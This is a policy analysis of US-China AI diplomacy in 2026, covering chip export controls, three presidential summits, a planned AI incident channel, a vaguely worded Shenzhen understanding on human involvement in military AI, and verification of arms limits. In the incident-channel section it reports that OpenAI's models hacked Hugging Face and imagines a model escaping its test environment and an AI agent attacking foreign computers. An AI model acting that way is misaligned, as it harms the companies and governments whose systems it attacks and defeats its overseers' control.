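The most serious difficulty is with limits on AI itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China that year. Selling China the B30A, a scaled-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, would cut the ratio to less than four to one. The institute opposed the sales, and its estimates cover two simplified cases, but they show how much the controls could affect the balance of computing power.

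Suppose the two governments wanted to cap computing power for military AI when the United States had 31 units and China had one. China would have good reason to refuse a freeze, which would leave it permanently far behind. The United States would have good reason to refuse an equal ceiling of ten units, which would let China grow tenfold while the United States shut down two thirds of its machines. Export controls make this kind of agreement harder to reach because they widen the gap between the two countries.

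The gap is much smaller when measured by model performance. Fudan cites Stanford University's finding that in March 2026 the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking. Each government can therefore cite a figure to argue that restraint is dangerous. Chinese officials can point to the computing gap, and American officials can say that chips are almost their only remaining advantage. After the Beijing summit Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

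Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, said the two countries could talk about AI because "we are in the lead", and that this was also why China was interested. But the protocol he proposed would keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and would require neither army to give anything up. This is roughly what the history of multiple warheads would suggest, since the leading state is willing to talk about subjects that don't affect its advantage.

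### Allies and blocs

Washington can't enforce these controls alone, because the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment needed to produce chips. Both agreed in early 2023 to restrict sales to China, and in 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill, the MATCH Act, to bring allied rules closer to American ones. Xiao complains of "exclusive technology alliances with like-minded partners". The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are also among the main supporters of Western-led principles for military AI, so Beijing could easily see the principles and the controls as parts of one policy.

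The Dutch case suggests that the link between chip export controls and China's refusals to endorse texts on military AI is weaker than it looks. China endorsed the call to action from the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, only weeks after the Dutch government had reportedly agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The controls may have contributed to China's later refusals, but nobody has shown that they did, and those refusals involved more detailed texts and followed a longer period of rivalry.

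The November rule may divide the friends of the United States more than it unites them against China. Singapore endorsed the American declaration on military AI and co-hosted the Seoul summit. Brazil has spoken for dozens of states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Their companies now need a licence to import chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. The bureau also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Governments treated this way have less reason to support US rules for military AI.

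### Controls and talks compared

The record shows no pattern of US contacts with China becoming rarer after Washington tightens chip controls and recovering after it relaxes them, which should happen if the controls prevented diplomacy.

| Period | Chip controls | Contacts between the two governments |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The first broad rule is still two months away | China cuts military contacts over Taiwan |
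| October–November 2023 | Washington tightens the rules | Arms control consultation; agreement to hold AI talks |
| May–November 2024 | Main controls stay in place | AI talks in Geneva; China halts arms control talks over Taiwan; Lima statement |
| April 2025 | Washington stops H20 sales | No AI talks |
| July–December 2025 | Washington allows the H20, then promises the H200 | Trade truce, but no AI talks |
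| January–May 2026 | Washington eases H200 licensing | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts overseas data centres | The presidents meet three days later |

The gap in AI talks from January 2025 to May 2026 spans both a chip ban and its reversal, so a new administration with other priorities explains it better than chips do. The governments had contact in most of these periods but made only general promises. A table of meetings can't show whether they would have agreed to more without the dispute.

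American officials' accounts of the May 2026 summit in Beijing seem to be stronger evidence. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls were not discussed. China nevertheless announced a government dialogue on AI. But Greer also told Bloomberg that chips were "not a major topic", a weaker claim, according to Fudan University. Trump first said that the subject "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up".

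On any of these accounts, the two governments agreed to a dialogue without settling the chip dispute. Beijing may have agreed to talk because Washington had already made a concession by approving H200 exports, though China was then refusing to take delivery of the chips. It is more likely that both governments set the dispute aside because it was difficult and a dialogue was easy to agree on. They could not set it aside in an agreement that limited AI or the computing power behind it.

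### The case that controls create leverage

Some American officials believe that pressure gets China to negotiate. AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings. The 2025 truce suggests that such pressure can work, although China's control of rare earths was at least as effective in persuading Washington.

A Cold War precedent supports the argument, since pressure delayed an agreement and then probably helped to produce one. In 1979 NATO decided to station new medium-range missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate over them at the same time. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, but it returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their missiles of this type.

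NATO said from the beginning what it would give up and what it wanted in return. Washington has not made such an offer on chips. In 2024 its officials said the controls were not up for negotiation, and in 2026 it allowed H200 sales to China in return for a tariff and to help American industry, without asking for any military commitment. A government that uses a restriction to hold back a rival for as long as possible can't also trade that restriction away.

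American promises to relax export controls are also hard to trust. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". That fairly describes the past two years. China would be unwise to accept a lasting limit on its armed forces in return for chips that the next commerce secretary could withhold. The argument for using the controls as leverage would be much stronger if Washington offered a specific relaxation for a specific military commitment, in an agreement it could not easily reverse.

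### Taiwan and older mistrust

Disputes over Taiwan explain the breaks in contact better than chip controls do. They led China to suspend military contacts in 2022, two months before the first major chip rule, and to suspend arms control talks in 2024. China has not publicly cancelled an AI or arms control meeting mainly because of a chip rule, even in the week of the November restrictions.

Some of the mistrust is older than the chip controls, since arms control talks had already lapsed after 2018. China fears that American chips contain hidden means of access, and the United States fears that civilian chips will reach the Chinese military. Both fears arise because each side plans for war with the other, and ending the controls would not change that.

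The chip issue is also hard to separate from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argues in DigiChina that buying the chip would tie China's AI industry more closely to the island, which may make the purchase harder for Beijing to accept. Trump cannot easily reduce support for Taiwan without endangering the supply of chips to American companies. A crisis over the island would therefore threaten both countries' AI industries just when their armed forces most needed to talk.

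Chip controls look like a minor obstacle to meetings and statements of principle, and a more serious one to limits on the AI systems themselves. They should interfere least with rules for how drones and ships behave when they meet, since those don't depend on who has more computing power. They could interfere most with agreements that rely on counting chips, because China would hesitate to show inspectors the hardware that the US is trying to keep from it. If China refused to discuss naval drones until it got relief on chips, that would be evidence that the controls are a bigger obstacle than they appear.

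## The US-China summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Over the year they agreed on a government dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, both of which the two governments put in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that agreement is known only from his account.

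| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No written statement on an AI dialogue at first | Announced a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange "by November"; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump said guardrails were good; Bessent described the military understanding | AI should stay "always under human control" |

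### Beijing: one government announces a dialogue

China had raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when the presidents met in South Korea in October 2025, but they did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, urged Trump to go further in Beijing by reaffirming the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, letting experts work out what it meant in practice, and extending the talks to conventional weapons. The two governments had no agreed way to handle incidents such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target or one country's autonomous ship colliding with the other's.

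Neither government announced anything of this kind after the summit. China said the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. Washington was open to talks, however. During the summit Bessent told CNBC, "We're gonna set up a protocol" (quoted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent*, 2026). He wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as adding that Washington would build in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing would hardly have described the talks that way, which may be one reason the governments did not issue a joint statement.

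Both governments used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* shows that they meant different things by it. In Washington, strategic stability usually means lowering the risk of war between rivals. For Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi, it also required the United States to keep competition within "proper limits" and respect China's "core interests". Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, according to the Chinese readout, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

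If China regards the AI dialogue as part of strategic stability in its own, wider sense, it could suspend the dialogue after the next large arms sale to Taiwan, as it suspended the arms control talks in 2024. This time Chinese officials could answer American complaints by saying that the two sides had agreed on the link in Beijing.

### Washington: two texts that nearly match

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Diplomats from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but these talks were between the officials who negotiate tariffs.

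The arrangement has some advantages, since Bessent and He meet often and each reports to his president on the issues the presidents care most about. But neither has any authority over his country's military. The arrangement also makes it easy to bargain over AI, tariffs and chips together. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

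Trump meanwhile sounded opposed to any agreement. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Within hours Xi, standing beside him at the White House, said that people had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By then Bessent had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

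The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing did not comment immediately, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but it released its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both governments promised a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents, and unlike in May, both put these commitments in writing.

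The two governments' accounts differ in small but instructive ways. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen "by November", and China wrote "in November". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's English text used "AI" throughout. The name is unimportant, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when an American official reports an agreement that no Chinese text confirms.

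AI's place on China's list also gives an idea of how important it was at the summit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts it seventh, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. A paragraph after the list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither the military promise nor the AI promise refers to the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

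### Did the November round take place?

The US-China AI talks planned for November 2026 probably did not take place, at least as a formal meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described them only as "due". A week later, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, ran an essay by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, with a photo caption that still described the dialogue as set for November. By early December neither government appears to have announced a date, a place or a list of delegates, so there is no evidence that soldiers took part. The September talks give no reason to expect that they did, because a finance minister and a vice premier led them.

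A private meeting is possible but unlikely. Both governments publicised the New York talks within days, and both would have wanted credit for keeping their word. They may instead count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised "exchange", which would mean they met their deadline without their experts meeting. Before the summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

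Bessent expected experts from the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the governments planned to work on specific problems in November because time had been very short in September. The account listed three problems: a common scale for AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a way to bring more countries into the discussion.

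Without that meeting, the incident channel has been named but has no known rules. The second round of AI talks that the two governments promised in 2024 never took place either. A delay of a few weeks would not mean much this time, since the presidents are still meeting. If the dialogue has not been held by spring, the September promise will look much like the unfulfilled 2024 promise.

### What an incident channel has to settle

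Berkowitz notes that commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was in fact a teleprinter. The two governments preferred written messages because translators could work on them carefully and leaders could think before replying. Operators also sent each other test messages every hour so that they would notice any fault before a crisis. A channel for AI incidents needs similar preparation, starting with an agreement on its purpose.

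#### What counts as an incident

In 1971 the American and Soviet governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They promised the same for unidentified objects detected by their warning systems and for signs of interference with those systems. An officer who read the agreement would know roughly which events to report, but no such definition exists for AI incidents. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and, in September, of incidents related to national security.

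In summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. If they had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead, technicians in Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers and had to decide whether it came from a test that went wrong, a criminal or an American intelligence agency. A quick message from Washington could have helped, but nobody has said whether such an event would be serious enough to require one.

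A warning required only after damage in the other country will usually come too late to prevent it. Requiring one for any loss of control over a model would make each government report failures that never left a laboratory, and companies would resist telling a foreign rival about them. A workable rule might cover any AI system that its operators cannot stop and that has reached, or could soon reach, the other country's networks or armed forces. This would have covered the imagined attack on the Chinese cloud company but not a model that misbehaved on an isolated computer.

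#### Who answers

Neither government has publicly named the office that will run the channel, as EconoTimes points out. Bessent and He negotiated it, but a treasury does not normally keep a technical team on duty overnight. The choice of office also determines what the channel can do. A cybersecurity agency could block an attack but might not know whether its own country's army was responsible. A military command could answer that question but might have no contact with the company whose model had escaped.

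A hotline is also of little use if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defense secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. A duty officer with standing permission to confirm a few basic facts would depend less on current politics than a minister would. But China's leaders tightly control contact with foreign militaries and might be reluctant to grant that permission.

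#### How fast

Private companies run most of the models concerned, and governments cannot report incidents they do not know about. Suppose an AI agent starts attacking foreign computers. Its developer notices after 6 hours, takes 12 more to work out what happened and then tells the government. Officials need another 12 hours to approve a message and 2 to translate it. The warning arrives 32 hours after the attack began, which is at least 8 hours too late if the other government decided how to respond within a day.

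A short first notice would avoid most of that delay. The developer could call officials as soon as it noticed the attack, and they could send a form that both governments had already translated. The form would state that a system is out of control, that the government did not order the attack, and that details will follow. If officials needed 2 hours to send it, the notice would arrive 8 hours after the attack began instead of 32. The first notice would sometimes be wrong, so both sides would have to accept corrections without treating them as proof of bad faith.

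#### What each side may disclose

The receiving government mainly needs to know when the incident began, which systems are affected, whether it is still going on and how to block it. It does not need the model or an account of how the developer trained it. But even a brief warning that a model has broken out of its test environment reveals to a rival that the model can do so, and a description of the flaw it used might help someone else exploit it.

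A government could also deceive its rival by attacking on purpose and then reporting an accident. A warning will therefore be more believable if it comes with evidence the other side can check, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, or if the sender shuts the system down while the victim watches the attack stop. The 1971 agreement similarly required the government whose weapon was involved to try to make it harmless.

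Yuyuan Tantian also wants consequences for a government that fails to report. It is hard to see what these could be, since neither country will accept penalties set by the other. Yuyuan Tantian argues more convincingly that without reports, the two governments will have no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. Learning this way requires frequent reports of modest incidents, but a crisis line works best with a few important ones. The governments could report modest incidents at a regular meeting and keep the channel for important ones.

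The two governments tried something similar in 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets and set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. The ministers met three times by the end of 2016, and a successor dialogue met once, in 2017. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise on hacking, and Stokes and Remler cite Beijing's poor record on that deal as a reason for vigilance. The precedent also suggests that a channel between these governments can lapse soon after the leaders who created it lose interest or leave office.

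### The military channels

The two armed forces, unlike the AI experts, did meet in November.

| Channel | State of play in 2026 | Purpose | Public sign that it covers AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime safety talks | Met in Hawaii on 28–29 May and in Shanghai on 18–20 November | Review how ships and aircraft behave when they meet | None |
| Crisis communication group | Met in Washington on 2–3 November | Improve contact and prevent misunderstandings | None |
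| Crisis memorandum | Promised in September; no announced signature by early December | Strengthen communication in a crisis | None |
| AI incident channel | Agreed in September; no published rules | Warn of serious AI incidents | Yes, but any military role is unknown |

The maritime talks are the most established. They take place under a 1998 agreement, and since 2014 the two militaries have also had written rules for encounters at sea, which they later extended to the air. In Shanghai, officers reviewed how both sides had followed those rules over the past year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This resembles the routine that sustained the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The meeting went ahead even though Washington had tightened its chip controls two days before it opened.

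The rules were written for crewed vessels, though, and fit uncrewed craft badly. International law defines a warship partly as having a crew under military discipline, so it is doubtful whether an autonomous boat counts as one. Such a boat also cannot answer a radio call unless someone ashore is listening. The officers could deal with this without agreeing on a definition of AI. For instance, each side could promise that its uncrewed boats will broadcast an identifying signal and a frequency on which a human operator will reply. This would be a natural topic for 2027, but the public accounts do not include the topics the officers chose.

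The crisis communication group deals with what happens after an encounter goes wrong. It met for the fourth time in November, and China's defence ministry described an "in-depth exchange of views" on strengthening communication and avoiding miscalculation (Global Times, 2026), but outsiders can learn little from that description. The memorandum would be more useful if it named the commanders who should talk to each other and set a deadline for their response. The two militaries have had a telephone link since 2008 and agreed in 2015 on procedures for using it in a crisis, so another text on how to place a call would add little unless it also made the other side more likely to answer.

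These channels leave a gap because the officials who discuss AI have no authority over weapons, and the officers who discuss encounters between weapons have no public mandate to discuss AI. If an American and a Chinese drone collided in the South China Sea, someone would first have to decide whether to use the military telephone or the AI channel, and the drones' operators might not be able to explain why their software had acted as it did. The maritime group could review the accident months later. The simplest remedy would be to send one officer from the crisis group to the AI dialogue, whenever it meets.

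### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. He described the understanding in three slightly different ways:

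- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Each version is narrower than the one before. The first covers every military decision an AI system makes, the second only major actions, and the third only the moment when a major operation begins. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may not have intended any difference. But no written text settles which version the presidents accepted.

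#### "Involved"

A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who takes a few seconds to approve each of an AI system's recommendations is involved, and an officer who only watches a screen arguably is too. "Control" suggests that the person understands what is about to happen and can prevent it. The United States resisted that word in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and preferred human "judgment". Bessent also spoke of "judgment" ten days before his CNBC interview.

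According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account of the Shenzhen meeting said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used nearly the same phrase about AI in general at the White House in September. Each government may therefore have described the same conversation in the terms it already preferred. That would explain why they produced no common sentence, since they would have had to choose between "control" and the American term.

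#### "Major military actions"

The presidents also left "major" undefined. A missile strike on a naval base would clearly qualify, but sinking one uncrewed boat might not, even though it could start a larger fight. If an AI system directs 500 drones and each destroys one truck, no single decision is major, but together the strikes might destroy an army's supplies.

The word "launched" allows still more, because a commander who sends out a group of drones has launched the operation even if the drones then choose all their own targets for two days. The table compares the 2024 nuclear statement from Lima with two readings of the Shenzhen understanding. The strict reading requires a person to take part in every decision to use force, while the loose reading only requires a person to approve the start of a major operation.

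| Use of AI | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, strict reading | Shenzhen, loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program launches nuclear weapons by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A program advises the president that missiles are coming | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A program begins a cyberattack on a power grid by itself | Not covered | Forbidden | Forbidden if the attack is "major" |
| A commander launches drones that choose their own targets | Not covered | Forbidden | Allowed |
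| A ship's guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically | Not covered | Forbidden | Allowed |

Neither government could accept the strict reading. An anti-ship missile that flies at 900 metres a second and comes over the horizon 27 kilometres away leaves a ship 30 seconds to respond. If twelve arrive together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have two and a half seconds per missile. Since 2012, American policy has also allowed weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Washington almost certainly has the loose reading in mind, which would probably not require either military to give up a weapon it now has.

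#### Broader than Lima, and weaker

The Shenzhen understanding goes much further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional war and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. Beyond nuclear weapons, the Lima statement had only a general sentence about developing military AI prudently. If Xi did accept that no program may start a major operation, this is the first time the two leaders have agreed on a rule about who decides to use conventional force. The rule addresses the danger that an attack nobody ordered could start a war neither government wants.

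As an agreement, however, the Shenzhen understanding is much weaker than the Lima statement. Both governments published the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in closely matching words. The Shenzhen understanding is in none of the written statements released after the talks, as VOA noted in November, so a Chinese officer would have no text to consult to learn what his country had promised. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The word "involved" also sets a lower standard than the "human control" that Xi and Biden endorsed. The two governments should therefore not let the Shenzhen understanding replace the Lima statement.

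The presidents probably exchanged a few words in favour of human involvement, which Bessent then turned into something more precise. He is unlikely to have invented the agreement, because he leads the American side of the AI dialogue and called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements, which would be risky if Beijing might deny it. Xi had also accepted the nuclear version of the principle two years earlier and was saying much the same in public about AI in general. A Chinese statement repeating the phrase about major military actions would show that this explanation is too sceptical.

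### The three-power declaration

President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three issued a four-point joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. In the last point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

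The sentence about nuclear war dates from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, but the promised dialogue is newer. China still refuses three-way talks on reducing arsenals, but it can discuss risks without accepting a numerical limit on its own. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue, and Putin told reporters that it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

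The declaration does not mention AI. The three leaders missed an opportunity to adopt the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed some version of it, and Russia apparently has not. Russia might have refused, since it voted against a UN resolution on the subject in 2025, though the United States also voted against it. It is not known whether anyone proposed the sentence in Shenzhen.

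AI could still enter the three-way dialogue as one of the nuclear risks. False alarms from warning software would be a good subject, because a false alarm in any one of the three countries would endanger the other two, and they could discuss it without comparing the size of their arsenals. At the same summit, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms among the three powers, and Wang Yi said that officials would keep coordinating. Including Russia also has a drawback, because its relations with Washington could delay progress on a subject on which the United States and China had already agreed.

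### Why talk to Beijing and reject global rules?

The administration's position looks contradictory. In September, Trump dismissed a "globalist scheme" in the same week that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, negotiated an AI channel with China. In November, American diplomats in Geneva opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons while Bessent praised an understanding that humans must be involved in using them.

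The two policies are more consistent than they seem. At the United Nations, more than a hundred governments can write rules that would apply to American companies and armed forces, including governments that have no advanced AI and would give up nothing in return. In talks with Beijing, the United States can refuse anything it dislikes, and it could gain restraint or a warning from the only country with comparable technology. Washington also accepts agreements among friends, and days before Shenzhen it signed one with nine countries on AI supply chains. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by criticising "closed and exclusive" small circles, China News Service reported.

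Bessent's other reason is that the United States can safely talk while it leads. He also warned that the countries' interests "will not always coincide", and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A more ordinary explanation is that Trump likes personal agreements with powerful leaders, and a channel with China is an easy success to announce after a summit that produced few others.

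China has different reasons for talking. It wants the United Nations to take the lead on AI, but direct talks also give it recognition as America's equal, which Liu considers one of Xi's main aims. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). It would like the results to feed into a wider system with more countries, which is the last of the three tasks on Yuyuan Tantian's list. Washington has shown no interest in that, so the two governments may agree on a rule but disagree about whether to bring it to other countries.

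Allies have reason to be uneasy about this arrangement. In 2023 the United States wrote principles on military AI with friendly states but not with its rivals. It is now discussing the subject with China, its main rival, and Liu warns that allies may hear about the results only afterwards. Japan and South Korea would be close to any American-Chinese incident at sea, and their drones will operate there too. A rule made by the American and Chinese navies would protect Japan and South Korea only if it also covered encounters with third countries.

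#### How much the summits achieved

Supporters can fairly say that the two governments have more ways to talk about AI and military accidents than they had a year ago. In early 2026 they had no official AI dialogue. By November their presidents had met three times and their naval officers twice, and each government had promised in writing to warn the other about AI incidents. Stokes and Remler argue that such talks can at best keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop escalation toward war. They call this "no small feat". They also consider military AI the easiest part of the AI agenda to make progress on, because both countries want to avoid an accidental war, whereas their companies compete for the same markets.

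American sceptics usually object that China will break its promises, so any agreement will bind only the United States. This is a serious objection to a limit on weapons, but it does not apply well to what the presidents agreed in 2026. The United States would lose little if it sent a warning and China did not send one in return, and under the loose version of the Shenzhen understanding, American commanders would keep doing what they already do.

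The more convincing criticism is that the agreements require too little. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right that competition won't affect the understanding, that is probably because the understanding doesn't limit anything the two countries are competing for. Like the Lima statement, it may still make each side a little more confident of the other's intentions.

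That confidence depends on each government knowing what the other has accepted. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide the future of their trade truce. One sentence on human involvement, published in English and Chinese, would show whether Xi agrees with Bessent's account.

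## Whether rivals could verify limits on military AI

The agreements that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 require so little that neither government needs to inspect the other. If a limit required them to give up something valuable, each would want to check that the other was complying, but inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal where the inspected side is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limits on weapons.

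### The trade-off in numbers

In their model, one state could build a weapon in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it. But if monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by exploiting the weaknesses it has found than by keeping the deal. It can promise not to use what its inspectors learn, but the other state has little reason to believe that promise.

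A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a deal can fail. Suppose B promises not to build a weapon, and A inspects B. Keeping the deal is worth 10 to B, and having no deal is worth 0. If B cheats and A misses it, B gains 40 and A loses 40. If A catches B, the deal ends and B gets 0. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating earns B an average of 40(1 − *p*). B keeps its word only if that is no more than 10, so *p* must be at least 75 per cent. If *p* is lower, A won't sign, because B would cheat and A could lose 40.

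B also loses some security by being inspected, whether or not it cheats. Suppose this loss rises in proportion to the chance of detection. When detection is certain, the loss is 8 if B is a fairly open country and 20 if it is a secretive one.

| Chance of detection | B's average gain from cheating | Security cost if B is open | Security cost if B is secretive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 2 | 5 |
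| 50% | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 75% | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 7.2 | 18 |

An open B can accept a 75 per cent chance of detection because the deal still gives it a payoff of 4. A secretive B would refuse because its payoff would be −5. It would accept at most a 50 per cent chance, and at that level A expects it to cheat. No level of inspection suits both A and a secretive B, although both would gain if B made the promise and kept it. With these payoffs, a deal is impossible whenever inspection thorough enough to make detection certain would reduce B's payoff by more than about 13.3.

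If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, a deal would be possible however strong B's temptation to cheat. Even if undetected cheating were worth 1,000 to B, A would need a 99 per cent chance of detecting it, and B could allow that without revealing any other secrets. A deal is also possible if A can detect enough cheating with its own satellites and spies. SALT I worked this way, because satellites could count missile silos.

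Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In the 1920s and 1930s, the naval powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. But Britain resisted inspections of its other forces, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

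The theory fits these cases well, but states may argue over inspections when the real obstacle is something else. In 1970, for example, the White House demanded inspections because it wanted to keep its multiple-warhead missiles.

The security risk of inspections can also fall. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. It later asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises Vaynman's 2026 book, in which she argues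 that domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can make such agreements possible.

Fujimoto and Benz describe equipment that measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They say AI has no equivalent, because experts do not agree on how to measure in advance what harm a system might do.

### What an outsider could see

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies and asked how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy used each one. States reached almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. To detect a violation, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would also see many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination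 a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. But they treat AI as one technology, and some promises about AI would be easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider could observe | What a software change could hide |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | Doctrine, exercises, staff at launch sites, physical keys and switches | A program that used to advise now gives the order, or takes over if leaders stop responding |
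| Limits on autonomous weapons | Number, size and range of drones; tests; how many operators control them | A drone that used to ask for approval now chooses its own targets |
| Limits on large-scale AI training or use | Data centres, power lines, cooling equipment, chip purchases | Which model the chips are training or running, and for whom |

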